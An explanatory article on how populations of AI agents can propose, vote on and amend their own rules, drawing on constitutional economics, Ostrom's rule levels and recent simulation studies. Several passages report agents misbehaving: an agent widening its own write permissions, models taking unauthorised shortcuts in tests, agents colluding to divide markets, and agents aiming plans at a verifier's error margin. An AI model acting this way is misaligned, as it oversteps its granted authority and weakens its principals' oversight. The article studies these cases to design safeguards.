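# How AI agents can choose their own rules and keep them acceptable to people

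## What it means for AI agents to choose their own rules

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as calling software tools, sending messages, buying things or reserving equipment. Companies run many such agents side by side, and agents with different owners increasingly meet on the same platforms. A set of AI agents that interact under common rules is called an agent population. Its rules have to cover who may use which resources, how much they may use, and what happens when an agent takes more than its share. People write these rules in most systems, but in some the agents propose rules, vote on them and amend them later, and whatever passes binds the whole group.

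Speed is one reason to let agents choose their own rules. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) is aimed at vehicle networks, cloud services and energy grids, where decisions come too quickly and too often for an operator to step in and no central controller oversees all the participants. The need for common rules extends beyond such systems. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) points out that making each agent safe separately does not establish what happens when safe agents bargain with one another, or who is responsible for a harm that no single agent chose.

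### Choosing rules and choosing within them

The central distinction comes from economics. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) separated the choice of rules from the choices people make under them. Suppose a block of flats has one washing machine. A resident deciding whether to wash tonight or tomorrow is choosing within the rules. The residents also have to choose the rule for taking turns, such as a sign-up sheet, a fixed rota or first come, first served. That rule affects hundreds of later evenings, and they choose it before anyone knows who will be in a hurry on which evening. Econlib's short biography *James M. Buchanan* compares the two levels to setting the rules of a game and playing it. Buchanan spent much of his later career urging economists to study how rules are chosen, a field now called constitutional economics, and won the 1986 Nobel Prize in economics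 for his work on it.

An experiment with language-model agents shows the same two levels. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds lawmaking to GovSim, a simulated fishery in which the stock collapses if the agents catch too much. In each round, the agents first decide how many fish to take. They then discuss possible laws in ordinary language, write them as short Python programs and vote. Before the vote, a checking program tests each proposal in isolation and reports the results. Enacted laws stay in force in later rounds. Deciding how many fish to take is a choice within the rules, while voting for a law that caps everyone's catch is a choice of rules. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate at which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. Under fatal scarcity the advantage disappeared, which is unsurprising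 because a law cannot increase the catch.

One reason to separate choosing rules from making decisions under them is that people who disagree about single decisions can often agree on how to make them. In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock reason that a lasting rule will put each member on the winning side of some decisions and the losing side of others. A member who cannot foresee which (later writers speak of a veil of uncertainty) has good reason to want a rule that serves members generally. But the chapter also notes that members of a group that already dominates, and expects to keep dominating, have no economic reason to accept rules that give everyone else an equal part.

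Another answer is that a group does better with several decision rules than with one. A decision that could take something valuable from a member needs wide agreement, but a routine decision doesn't justify the time that takes. Buchanan and Tullock turned this into a calculation of costs. They also drew a definition from it, under which a group that makes every decision by the same rule has no constitution in the normal sense of the word.

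To choose a voting rule, a group must already have some way of choosing, and that way of choosing must itself have come from somewhere. Buchanan and Tullock called this an infinite regression and avoided it by assuming unanimity at the deepest level, so that a change of rules counts as an improvement only if everyone agrees to it. In software, the regression ends with whoever deploys the platform and writes the first voting procedure before any agent has voted. In the GovSim experiment, the researchers decided which actions a law could regulate, how the checking program worked and how votes were taken. Saying that agents "choose their own rules" therefore leaves open how many of the rules they choose and whether they also choose the procedure for choosing them.

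### Ostrom's three levels

In *Governing the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied fishers, herders and irrigators who managed shared resources themselves, some of them for centuries, and sorted their rules into three levels of depth.

- *Operational rules* bear on daily action: when and where a farmer may draw water, who watches the others, what penalty follows a theft.
- *Collective-choice rules* bear on how the operational rules come about, for instance how an irrigation association sets and revises the rotation of turns.
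- *Constitutional-choice rules* determine who is eligible to take part and how the group crafts its collective-choice rules. Whether the association should have a governing body of five members or nine is a question at this depth.

When people change the rules at one level, they hold the deeper rules fixed for the time being. Ostrom likened this to nested computer languages, where the software at one level can do only what the software and hardware beneath it allow. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which lets everyone plan around rules that will probably still be there next season. The groups Ostrom studied moved back and forth between levels as problems arose. People without the authority to move between levels "are stuck in a single-tier world," Ostrom wrote, and can only pick the best strategy within limits set by others. An agent whose operator writes every rule is in the same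 position.

For Ostrom, a working rule is one that people know about, monitor and enforce, and it may differ a good deal from the law on paper. Language-model agents produce laws on paper easily. In one of the games in *Internal vs. External* (2026), players pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. After deliberating, a group of agents adopted a text under which contributions below the minimum "are automatically adjusted", but nothing in the simulation adjusted them. The agents read the sentence and decided for themselves whether to comply, so by Ostrom's test they had passed a law but did not yet have a working rule.

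Many design decisions require distinguishing only two classes of rule. An ordinary rule, such as a quota or a price, sets what agents may do. A constitutional rule governs how other rules are made, changed or enforced, and this class includes both of Ostrom's upper levels. The most important constitutional rule is usually the amendment rule, which sets the procedure and the majority needed to change an existing rule.

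### From field studies to software

Computer scientists were building rule systems for groups of programs long before language models. Ghoroghi describes the standard form, the electronic institution, as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. Pitt and colleagues brought Ostrom's work into this field. She had found eight principles in long-lived institutions, and they wrote six of them in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their effects. A program can use this language to work out who holds which role and which powers at any moment.

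Ostrom's levels became layers of protocol. An object-level protocol handles the daily business of requesting and allocating, a meta-level protocol changes how that business runs, and a further layer could change the meta-level protocol in turn. For the allocation of a shared resource, the nesting runs as follows:

1. The members' votes, counted by a fixed method *k*, select the counting method for the next ballot.
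2. The members' votes, counted by that method, select an allocation method, for example a queue or equal rations.
3. The members' demands, put through that allocation method, yield each member's share.

The first two steps are collective-choice rules, and the third is an operational rule. Different roles have different powers: a "head" runs the ballots and allocates resources, a "gatekeeper" admits members, and a "monitor" reports those who take too much.

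Pitt and colleagues then tested the principles in simulation, with 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of at most 10,000 units that refilled at changing rates. In the first set of trials, every member obeyed the rules, while half the outsiders stole. When the institution policed its boundary strictly but had no working allocation method, the pool ran dry in every trial after about 140 time steps. When policing was strict and an outside party chose the allocation method, a fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long. When the members voted on the method, all 100 institutions survived to the end of the simulation.

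This result is weaker evidence for self-government than it looks. The outside party applied the same reasoning as the members but reconsidered the method only once every 50 steps, whereas the members voted at every step. Much of the difference may therefore come from how often the method was reconsidered rather than who chose it. The simulated members also had very little to disagree about. Each weighed the level of the pool against its own greed, then voted for a queue when the resource seemed plentiful and for rations when it did not. No member could propose a method that favoured itself by name.

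The top level of Ostrom's hierarchy also remained empty. Ghoroghi credits Pitt and colleagues with implementing the hierarchy, but they state that they define no constitutional-choice rules, and both the method *k* and the holder of the head's office stay fixed. Later simulations went higher in the hierarchy. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of lectures by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), describes populations in which agents can amend only some rules. In one experiment, agents in two hostile camps could amend the rule on who counts as a citizen. When the camps were equal in size, each won about half the time, but with a split of 51 to 49, the larger camp won 90 per cent of the time. The power to amend the membership rule turned a slim majority into a large advantage, which is the usual argument for entrenchment, or making some rules harder to change than others.

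Language models have since changed the form that rules take. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes how older systems expressed norms in formal logic, which let a designer prove that agents who followed them would never reach certain bad states, such as gridlock or an exhausted resource. Language-model agents use norms written in ordinary language, which work more by guiding the agents' reasoning before they act than by punishing them afterwards. Agents can draft and debate these rules far more easily, but it is far harder to prove what the rules will do. Writing laws as code, as in the GovSim experiment, restores some of the precision of formal logic.

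### Two meanings of "constitution"

Readers who know the word "constitution" from AI probably know it as the name of a training text. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a single model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of written principles, and this shapes how it tends to behave. A constitution for an agent population applies while the agents run. It binds many agents at once, whoever built them, and sets what they may do, whatever their inclinations. Ghoroghi regards the two as complements, since no polity has relied on good character alone. Thorough training may make a model honest and considerate, but the model still needs a rule to know how many hours on a shared machine belong to its owner.

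The runtime sense of "constitution" is somewhat loose. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines a constitution as a set of natural-language rules, each with a short name, some guidance on behaviour and a priority level. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest priority. Such a set may contain only ordinary rules. Ghoroghi's stricter definition requires a constitution to bind every agent admitted to the group, govern how lower rules are made and repealed, be harder to amend than those rules, and be backed by machinery separate from the agents it binds. The stricter definition is more useful for a group that legislates, because most disputes about self-government concern the rules for changing rules. From here on, "constitution" means a set of runtime rules that includes some rules for changing rules.

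### Agents vote and people bear the results

Most AI agents act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. A population whose agents have different principals differs in kind from a team. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) say that agents form a society only if each can pursue its own interests, or those of its user, even where these conflict with the interests of other agents or of the platform. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together do not form a society, because they have separate functions but one goal.

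The agent that votes is therefore seldom the party affected by the outcome. In the buildings that Ghoroghi describes, owners, operators and tenants may each have an agent, and a tenant's agent can relax the agreed temperature band by up to one degree. If it trades that degree away, the tenant sits in a colder room.

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another may have aims or information that the other does not share. An AI agent can fail to serve its principal, the person or firm it acts for, without any plan to deceive. For example, a firm may score its agent on tasks completed when it wants a low quarterly bill. Agents may also follow their peers. In their survey of the field, Lee and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents changed their choices when they were unsure and the agents around them seemed confident.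 A vote changed for this reason carries no information about what the principal wants. Agents may also find that they do well together at other people's expense. Lee and colleagues mention simulated markets in which competing agents divided the market among themselves without being told to.

All this weakens the case for unanimity, which seemed the most secure part of Buchanan and Tullock's theory. They argue that unanimity protects everyone because no one will knowingly consent to a cost that falls on himself. This works only if the person voting also bears the cost. They knew that representation complicates matters and left it for a later stage of their analysis. But AI agents represent others from the start, and nine agents in full agreement may have nine dissatisfied principals. The fishery experiments don't settle the matter. In GovSim the agents that vote are also the ones that survive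 or perish, so the gain in survival is weak evidence of how agents vote on behalf of someone else.

### An invented example: nine agents and one cluster

In a hypothetical case, three firms, A, B and C, share a cluster that supplies 100 units of computing a day. Firm A runs five agents on it, firm B runs three and firm C runs one. Each agent submits jobs for its own firm, and the nine agents must agree on how to divide the 100 units.

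Dividing the daily units equally among agents gives each agent about 11.1, so A gets about 56, B about 33 and C about 11. Dividing them equally among firms gives each firm about 33. B receives the same amount either way, so the dispute is between A and C, over about 22 units a day. How it is settled depends on rules at all three of Ostrom's levels.

| Ostrom's level | What it settles | A possible rule in the cluster |
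|---|---|---|
| Operational | Daily use | Each agent may use up to 11 units a day |
| Collective choice | How the rules on daily use change | Five votes out of nine can change the division |
| Constitutional choice | Who takes part, and how the voting rule itself comes about | Each agent has one vote, and only the three firms together can alter this |

If five votes suffice, the agents of firm A can pass any division without votes from B or C. That is a conflict between firms, the kind constitutional economics has always studied. The cluster can also produce a conflict between the agents and all three firms. Suppose an agent proposes that any agent may borrow units today against its firm's share for next month. Every agent whose firm scores it on jobs finished this week gains from the proposal, so all nine might vote for it. Next month the firms would discover that much of their capacity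 had already been used, though none of them had agreed to the borrowing.

A procedure for adopting rules in such a group has to cover several matters, roughly in this order. The designers decide which rules the agents may change. Then someone has to draft proposals, either the agents in debate or an outside program that searches for rules that work. The designers also decide who votes, how much weight to give agreement among those voters, and how large a majority a rule needs. They have to account for how agents vote when a rule may hurt them, and stop a temporary majority from locking in rules that favour it. The principals need a way to give and withdraw their consent, which may mean making their approval part of ratification, the step that turns a proposal into a binding rule. Once a rule has passed, something must make the agents follow it.

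## Deciding which rules agents may change

A designer could let agents change every rule. Suber's *A Game of Self-Amendment* describes Nomic, a 1982 game in which players can use their moves to change the rules. Most of the starting rules only regulate how rules change, and the players can eventually rewrite all of them.

Language-model agents have had almost as much freedom. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Any proposal that won 70 per cent of the votes took effect, whether it added an article to the constitution, moved resources, created an agent or deleted one. Under identical rules, the outcome depended on the model. Ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour, and committed no crimes. Ten Grok 4.1 Fast agents were all dead within four days. Ten GPT-5-mini agents never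 voted, and none survived. Repeated runs of each town ended in broadly the same way. Nobody compared these towns with ones in which only people could change some of the rules, so the collapses don't prove that such a limit helps.

If people write every rule instead, the group loses the speed that made self-government attractive. Most designs fall in between and sort rules into tiers according to who may change them:

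- *Open rules* are those that agents change by their own vote, with no further approval.
- *Bounded rules* are those that agents change within limits people have set in advance.
- *Reserved rules* are those that only people change, though agents may propose amendments.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides rule-making between agents and people in an economy of agents with different owners. Agents set the budget, deadline and quality threshold for each piece of work. People set the smallest permitted quorum, the deposit an agent must put down, the speed at which reputations change and the conditions that freeze an agent's work. Agents therefore decide what work gets done, but not how they are judged. Before an agent-made law takes effect, a program checks it against a constitution written by people, for example to confirm that the budget is within bounds. This is only a design so far,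 since the experiments are still running. Ruan and Zhang describe the division as a design choice and do not derive it from a principle that would fit other systems.

Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* proposes the same nesting for online communities. Each community would write a constitution for an AI agent that runs its space, and the platform would impose a "meta-constitution" that limits what those constitutions may contain.

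The idea of letting agents change only some of their rules predates language models. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) divides a protocol into core rules, which never change, and "degrees of freedom", which the members may alter while the system runs. In the main example, agents share a single resource. They can choose among four ways of picking who uses it next, three limits on repeated turns and two rules about what the holder may do with it, giving 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rulebooks. A designer can test all 24 before the system starts. Artikis excludes three as inconsistent because they give an agent priority for requesting one kind of use and then let it use the resource for another.

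Agents that write rules in ordinary language or in code have no such finite list, so people have to limit what a rule can do instead of listing the permitted rules. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) tried this in a very small feasibility study. Six AI decision modules judged six proposals under a voting rule that they could modify once, as long as certain fixed conditions still held. The modification raised the number of accepted proposals from two to three and broke none of the conditions, but a single change is little evidence of what would happen after many.

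### When to reserve a rule

Ghoroghi offers a criterion for sorting rules, based on two costs from Buchanan and Tullock. External cost is the harm a party suffers from decisions made without its agreement, and decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock used expected costs, which require probabilities. Ghoroghi argues that nobody can defend one set of probabilities over another for matters such as energy prices over 25 years, and therefore uses worst cases. Under this criterion, designers should entrench a rule if the worst-case harm from letting the parties present amend it is greater than the worst-case harm from the rigidity and delay of entrenching it. The harm from amendments typically falls on people who are absent from the vote or who arrive later.

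"Worst case" here means the highest expected cost under any forecast that the parties consider reasonable. An invented calculation for the computing cluster shows the difference this makes. Suppose a rule caps how much an agent can borrow against its firm's future share, and the firms are deciding whether agents may raise the cap. The costs, in units of computing a day, depend on demand:

| | Ordinary month | Month of heavy demand |
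|---|---|---|
| Harm to the firms if agents can raise the cap | 2 | 30 |
| Cost of lost flexibility if they cannot | 10 | 1 |

If everyone agrees that one month in ten brings heavy demand, the expected harm is 4.8 units and the expected cost of rigidity is 9.1, so the agents should be free to change the cap. If the firms instead disagree, with estimates of the chance of heavy demand ranging from one in twenty to one in two, the worst expected harm is 16 units (at one in two) and the worst expected cost of rigidity is 9.55 (at one in twenty). The criterion now favours entrenchment because the firms disagree about future demand, even though the figures in the table are the same.

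This caution is sensible if the disagreement is honest. But a party that wants to entrench a rule for its own benefit could insist on a frightening forecast. The criterion doesn't specify who decides which forecasts are reasonable, and someone still has to estimate both downsides.

### An office building on a summer afternoon

Ghoroghi works through one hypothetical event in an office building to show how the tiers fit together. Ghoroghi chose the numbers and did not test the example with a real building or agent.

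At 13:20 an agent for the electricity grid asks the agent that operates the building to cut demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00, in return for payment. The building's agent has 60 seconds to commit. It can make the cut by cooling less, which lets the rooms warm up. Two rules limit how warm they may get.

The ordinary rule is a comfort band of 21 to 26 degrees Celsius. It is a bounded rule because an agent representing the tenants may raise the upper limit by up to one degree for events that bring compensation, and must log each use. The entrenched rule is a ceiling of 28 degrees in occupied rooms, a figure Ghoroghi calls a political choice, not a physical constant. The ceiling protects people who have no part in the bargain, including those who tolerate heat badly. Changing it requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human sign-off.

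A program called the verifier checks the agents' commands to the cooling equipment. It predicts temperatures with a simplified model of the building, with a declared error of plus or minus 1.2 degrees at 95 per cent confidence. For the comfort band rule, the verifier uses the central prediction, because the parties to that agreement can put a price on the risk. For the ceiling rule, it adds the full 1.2 degrees to the prediction, because the people at risk did not agree to anything.

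The tenants' agent consents to the extra degree. The operator's agent then submits a plan to save 150 kilowatts, more than the grid requested, because the payment rises with the saving. The verifier rejects the plan within four seconds and returns the reasons. The operator's agent then submits a gentler plan that pre-cools the building from 13:30 and saves 120 kilowatts. The verifier accepts it 47 seconds after the original request.

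| Peak temperature (°C) | Limit | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central prediction, for the relaxed comfort band | 27.0 | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| Prediction plus 1.2, for the entrenched ceiling | 28.0 | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Result | | Refused | Accepted |

The error margin also limits how far the tenants' agent can relax the band. The rules let it allow 27 degrees, but the ceiling less the margin is 26.8, so it can never use the last 0.2 degrees. Ghoroghi says that real models of this kind often have larger errors. With a margin of two degrees, the effective ceiling would fall to 26, and the agent could not relax the band at all. The quality of the measurements can matter as much as the wording of the rule when people set limits for agents.

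### Sorting the cluster's rules

Firm A has five of the cluster's nine agents, B has three and C has one. The firms might sort their rules like this:

| Matter | Tier | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Bounded | Agents may move units between firms, but each firm keeps at least 25 a day |
| Queue order | Open | Agents choose the order in which the day's jobs run |
| Membership | Reserved | The firms admit and remove agents |
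| Voting rights | Reserved | The firms decide who votes and how many votes a change needs |
| Record keeping | Bounded | Agents may record more than the firms require, never less |
| Suspending a rule | Reserved | The firms can halt any rule the agents have made |
| Agents' own permissions | Reserved | Only an agent's own firm can widen them |

Quotas need to follow demand, which can change daily, so waiting for three firms to approve every adjustment would be too slow. Without a limit, though, firm A's five agents could vote to cut C's share to zero. A minimum of 25 units per firm still leaves 25 of the 100 daily units for the agents to allocate. It also settles much of the dispute between A and C, because it rules out dividing the units equally among agents, which would give C only 11. Setting the minimum is therefore a political decision that the firms have to make themselves.

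**Queue order** can do little damage once the quotas are safe. Each firm still gets its units that day, so a bad order only delays a job by some hours, and the agents can change it the next day. But if a firm has jobs that must finish by noon, a delay can do more damage, so the queue also needs a limit, such as a maximum wait.

**Membership** affects every later vote. Suppose the firms required seven votes out of nine to change the quotas, and Firm A had five. By registering nine more agents, it would hold 14 votes out of 18, the same proportion as seven out of nine, and could change the quotas alone. Removing members is just as powerful, and some experiments have let agents do it. In the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the feedback on a proposed law had a standard way to report that the law would remove a player from the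 game.

**Voting rights** can let agents get around other protections, as a run of Artikis's protocol shows. Six agents can vote, the resource goes to whoever asked first, and a rule change needs a 75 per cent majority. Two agents far down the queue would prefer a random draw. They first propose lowering the required majority to more than half, which passes by five votes to one. The random draw then passes by three votes to two, which the old rule would have blocked. This second proposal is forbidden because it would make the system perform worse. The agent that proposed it incurs a sanction, but the new rule takes effect anyway. A limit on amendments therefore has to stop a forbidden change from taking effect (regimentation), since an agent may accept a penalty to get the rule it wants.

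**Record keeping** matters because nobody can contest a decision without evidence of what happened. Who holds the record also matters. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the Emergence World town, filled it with Grok agents and divided them among three organisations. One organisation hosted the system that checked actions and judged complaints. There were no crimes while the host was honest. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation held and checked the record itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

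Two of the researchers designed the record-sharing protocol they were testing, and the agents had no way to attack it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a partisan host is dangerous than that the protocol is secure. It gives the cluster a reason not to let firm A keep the only copy of the record.

**The power to suspend a rule** lets the firms respond when any of the other choices turns out badly. If agents could vote to remove this power, every other protection would last only as long as they allowed. Schneider's proposal similarly lets a supermajority vote override the community's governing agent. A suspension also needs a fallback. In Ghoroghi's building, if a plan is refused, the existing cooling schedule, which has already passed the verifier's checks, stays in force. The cluster could return to an equal division among the firms.

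**Agents' own permissions** cover what each agent can read, run and spend. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes an agent that had to create a file but had no permission to write in the user's home directory. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable locations and created the file, though the user had never asked for wider permissions. The paper's remedy is to let agents change settings that give them abilities but never settings that limit them.

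Similar lapses have appeared in tests of other agents. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. The most capable models took a shortcut in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, although at least one run succeeded within bounds on 86 per cent of the tasks analysed. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. But no attacker was involved, and the models that were best at finishing tasks tended to overstep more.

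People can reserve control over an agent's permissions and still let it improve its methods. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent can rewrite its own working instructions, but revisions last only if they pass a separate test, and the agent cannot edit the test or the record of what passed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its configuration, so that any change to its tools or instructions would cancel the credentials until the agent was authorised again. In the cluster, an agent that had modified itself could not vote or submit jobs until its firm had looked at the change.

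### Small changes that add up

Agents can sometimes reach a reserved outcome through a series of permitted steps. Artikis limits how far one proposal may depart from the current rules, to favour gradual change. But each accepted proposal becomes the new starting point, so the limit slows the agents down without restricting which rules they can eventually reach.

Suppose the cluster had no minimum share and each vote by the agents could move up to three units of daily quota between firms. Starting from equal shares, A's agents could cut C's quota from 33 units to 11 in eight votes. If they voted weekly, C would lose two thirds of its computing in two months without any single change looking dramatic. A minimum of 25 units prevents this because it stays fixed when the quotas change.

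Ghoroghi's comfort band has the same protection. The tenants' agent always counts its extra degree from 26, and the relaxation covers only that day's event, so the agent cannot add one degree to another and reach 28. But the example's rules don't limit how many afternoons the agent can allow the extra degree, so tenants who thought they had agreed to 26 degrees might spend most of a summer at nearly 27. Rules that limit the size of a change should also limit how often an agent can make it.

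Agents can also get around a reserved rule by changing a different one. They cannot expel C's agent, but they might set a minimum job size of 30 units. If C's share is 25, its agent keeps its membership, vote and quota but cannot run any jobs. Checking the text of each proposal against a list of reserved subjects would miss this. The fishery experiment has a better tool, which runs every proposed law on a copy of the current world and lists everything the law changes. This would reveal a law that removes a member. It would probably miss the minimum job size, which changes no quota and affects C only when it next submits a job. To catch that, the firms would have to compare what each of them received over a month with what the reserved rules entitle it to, and suspend recent changes when the two differ.

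### Rules that are too hard to change

Reserving too many rules for people also causes problems. In Ruan and Zhang's design, a shared treasury collects fees and pays for rewards, insurance and running costs. Under the default settings, it would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700. Only people can change the fee rates, so the agents could see the shortfall growing every month but could not raise the fees. Ruan and Zhang expect people to adjust the settings, which works only if people are monitoring the treasury.

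The cluster's minimum shares could fail in a similar way. If C finishes a large project and needs only five units a day, 20 units sit idle until the three firms agree on a new minimum. The firms could avoid this by letting C's agent lend units for a day at a time, much as the tenants' agent can relax the comfort band. In both cases the protection stays in the reserved tier, but the party it protects can waive part of it for a short time.

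Agents can also help people notice that a reserved rule has stopped working. In Artikis's protocol, when the system's expected performance falls below a set level, agents have a duty to propose a permitted change that would improve it. If agents had a similar duty to send proposals to the firms, people would still make the decision but wouldn't have to find the problem themselves, though this wouldn't make them answer any faster.

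Reserved rules can also conflict with one another. Ghoroghi describes a heatwave that coincides with a limit on the power supply and a fault in the cooling plant, so that no action the building can take, including carrying on as before, satisfies every reserved rule. At least one rule must be broken, and the agents have no authority to choose which. Ghoroghi leaves the ranking of these rules as an open research question. The firms in the cluster would benefit from ranking their reserved rules before such a conflict arises.

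### When the checker is wrong

Sorting rules into tiers works only if something can reliably determine whether a change is within its limits. In the cluster, a program can do much of this by counting, for example to check whether a firm received 25 units. In the building, the verifier has to forecast what a plan will do, so it can refuse a plan that would have been safe or permit one that breaks the ceiling.

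Ghoroghi proposes appeals, audits and compensation to deal with the verifier's mistakes. An operator who thinks a refusal was wrong can appeal to an independent body, where people judge the case after seeing the verifier's error record. If the meters show that a permitted plan broke the ceiling, an audit opens automatically, the verifier's margin is due for recalibration, and the people exposed to the heat receive compensation.

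Wrongly refusing a plan is harder to prove than wrongly permitting one. Sensors record what happens under a permitted plan, but nobody can measure the temperature a refused plan would have produced. Ghoroghi suggests replaying a refused plan on a more detailed model with the day's actual weather, and looking at accepted plans that came close to the limit. This is reasonable evidence, but the replay replaces one model's forecast with another's. A verifier that is too cautious could therefore go uncorrected for much longer than one that is too lax.

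The parties can only contest the margin if they know it, but agents that know it can aim for its edge. If the verifier's errors are symmetrical, a plan exactly at the limit has roughly a one-in-forty chance of breaking the ceiling. This risk is small for one afternoon but becomes considerable if every agent learns to submit such plans all summer. Ghoroghi proposes to cap the number of resubmissions, penalise agents whose results keep landing near the top of the predicted range, and widen the margin where the model has little data. All three measures make probing harder, but widening the margin also reduces what agents may do.

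Compensation also has limits. An operator who loses a payment through a wrongful refusal can receive the money later, but an office worker who spends the afternoon at 29 degrees has already suffered the harm, so Ghoroghi treats compensation as a supplement to the ceiling, not a substitute for it. Ghoroghi also leaves open who should pay: the building's owner, the company that maintains the verifier, the firms that sold the agents, or a fund that charges each agent in proportion to its use. The same question arises in the cluster, where firm C will need to know whom to bill if a faulty check blocks a change of quotas and causes C to miss a deadline. A and B will be much more willing to agree on an answer before that happens than after.

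## Drafting the rules by debate or by outside search

Once people decide which rules the agents may change, someone has to write them. In the computing cluster, the three firms could draft the first quotas and queue rules. The nine agents could propose rules and vote on them. Or a program could generate dozens of rulebooks, try each in a simulated cluster and keep whichever works best. Researchers have compared these three sources of rules directly, though only in small simulated games.

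### How an automated search finds rules

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes a search for the rules of a small simulated society. Six language-model agents live on a grid of 36 squares. One team of three gathers wood for a shelter, and the other gathers stone and gems for a market. Agents see only the squares next to them and can send messages, give things away, attack and steal. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two are left after 40 turns.

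The researchers gave each simulated society a stability score:

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

*P* is productivity (how much of the two projects the agents finished), *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* is the frequency of attacks and thefts. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the Overseer always removes four agents, *V* cannot exceed one third and *S* cannot exceed 0.6.

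The search then works as follows:

1. It starts from an existing rulebook, in this case a hostile one that told agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources.
2. A language model reads a rulebook together with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and rewrites it.
3. Six agents play two full simulations under the new rulebook.
4. A program averages the two scores.
5. The program files rulebooks in a grid according to their length and score. It keeps the new one if its cell is empty or holds a worse rulebook, which preserves some variety.
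6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for 30 rounds in three separate populations, which pass their best rulebooks to one another every five rounds.

That makes about 180 simulations, at a cost of $50 to $100. The separate populations help keep the search from getting stuck. One search with a single population got stuck at 0.255, and its agents broadcast messages every turn.

The successful search improved in jumps. The hostile rulebook scored zero, and dropping aggression raised the score to 0.104 in the first round. By round 18, a rule that sent agents towards whatever their team lacked most had brought it to 0.517. In round 23 the search found the rule that became the first of seven in the final rulebook: an agent carrying anything its team needs must deposit it at once. The researchers then compared the result with three other rulebooks, running each ten times:

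| Rulebook | Score | Productivity | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Be helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Found by search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

Under the general principles, an agent holding wood would stop to announce its location, because honesty seemed to require sharing information. Under the searched rules, it deposited the wood instead. Its teammates could predict this, so they had little need for messages.

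These results are good evidence that specific rules work better than vague ones. They are weaker evidence that a search drafts better rules than people do, because nobody who knew the game wrote a rulebook for it. The human entry consists of three general principles that don't mention when to deposit anything. Claude had one attempt and could write at most six rules. The paper describes Claude as knowing the objective, but the prompt in its appendix omits the formula and its weights, and includes a statement that the game has no explicit winner. By contrast, the model that rewrote rulebooks during the search was given the score every time.

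A later project gives some reason to think that a person could have done well. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that would help one group of agents wreck another group's work on a similar grid. No rulebook from the search matched a 20-line program the researchers wrote by hand, which eliminated every opponent by turn 8. When each candidate played only two test simulations, the search found a strong rulebook in round 5 but had drifted to a much weaker one by round 30. With five simulations per candidate, it stayed strong throughout. A poor rulebook can look good after two lucky simulations, and Kumar and colleagues recommend at least five for this kind of search.

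### Debate against search

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan set agents' own lawmaking against a search of this kind. They ran 180 simulations, each with six agents in two teams, and used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, throughout. Half the simulations compared three conditions (no rules, debated rules and searched rules) in three environments, with ten runs of each combination:

- The *gridworld* is the society described above, extended to 80 turns.
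- The *public goods game* gives each player ten tokens a round to keep or put into a shared pool. Players can also pay to punish one another.
- The *trading market* gives each agent a private stock of goods and a private goal, which it can reach only through barter.

The other half repeated the public goods game with different payoffs.

In the debate condition, the agents began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which passed if they won a simple majority of the votes cast. Despite the condition's name, agents voted without hearing any arguments, because the researchers had switched off the discussion phase. In the search condition, the agents received a finished rulebook and could not change it.

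The score used the same formula, with its parts adapted to each game. These are the average scores:

| Environment | No rules | Debate | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading market | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Rules found by outside search did clearly better than rules drafted by debate in the two environments where agents had to pool their efforts. In the trading market, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A good trade depends on what the two agents own and want, which no general rule can specify in advance. The search produced only mild advice for this market, such as accepting fair offers.

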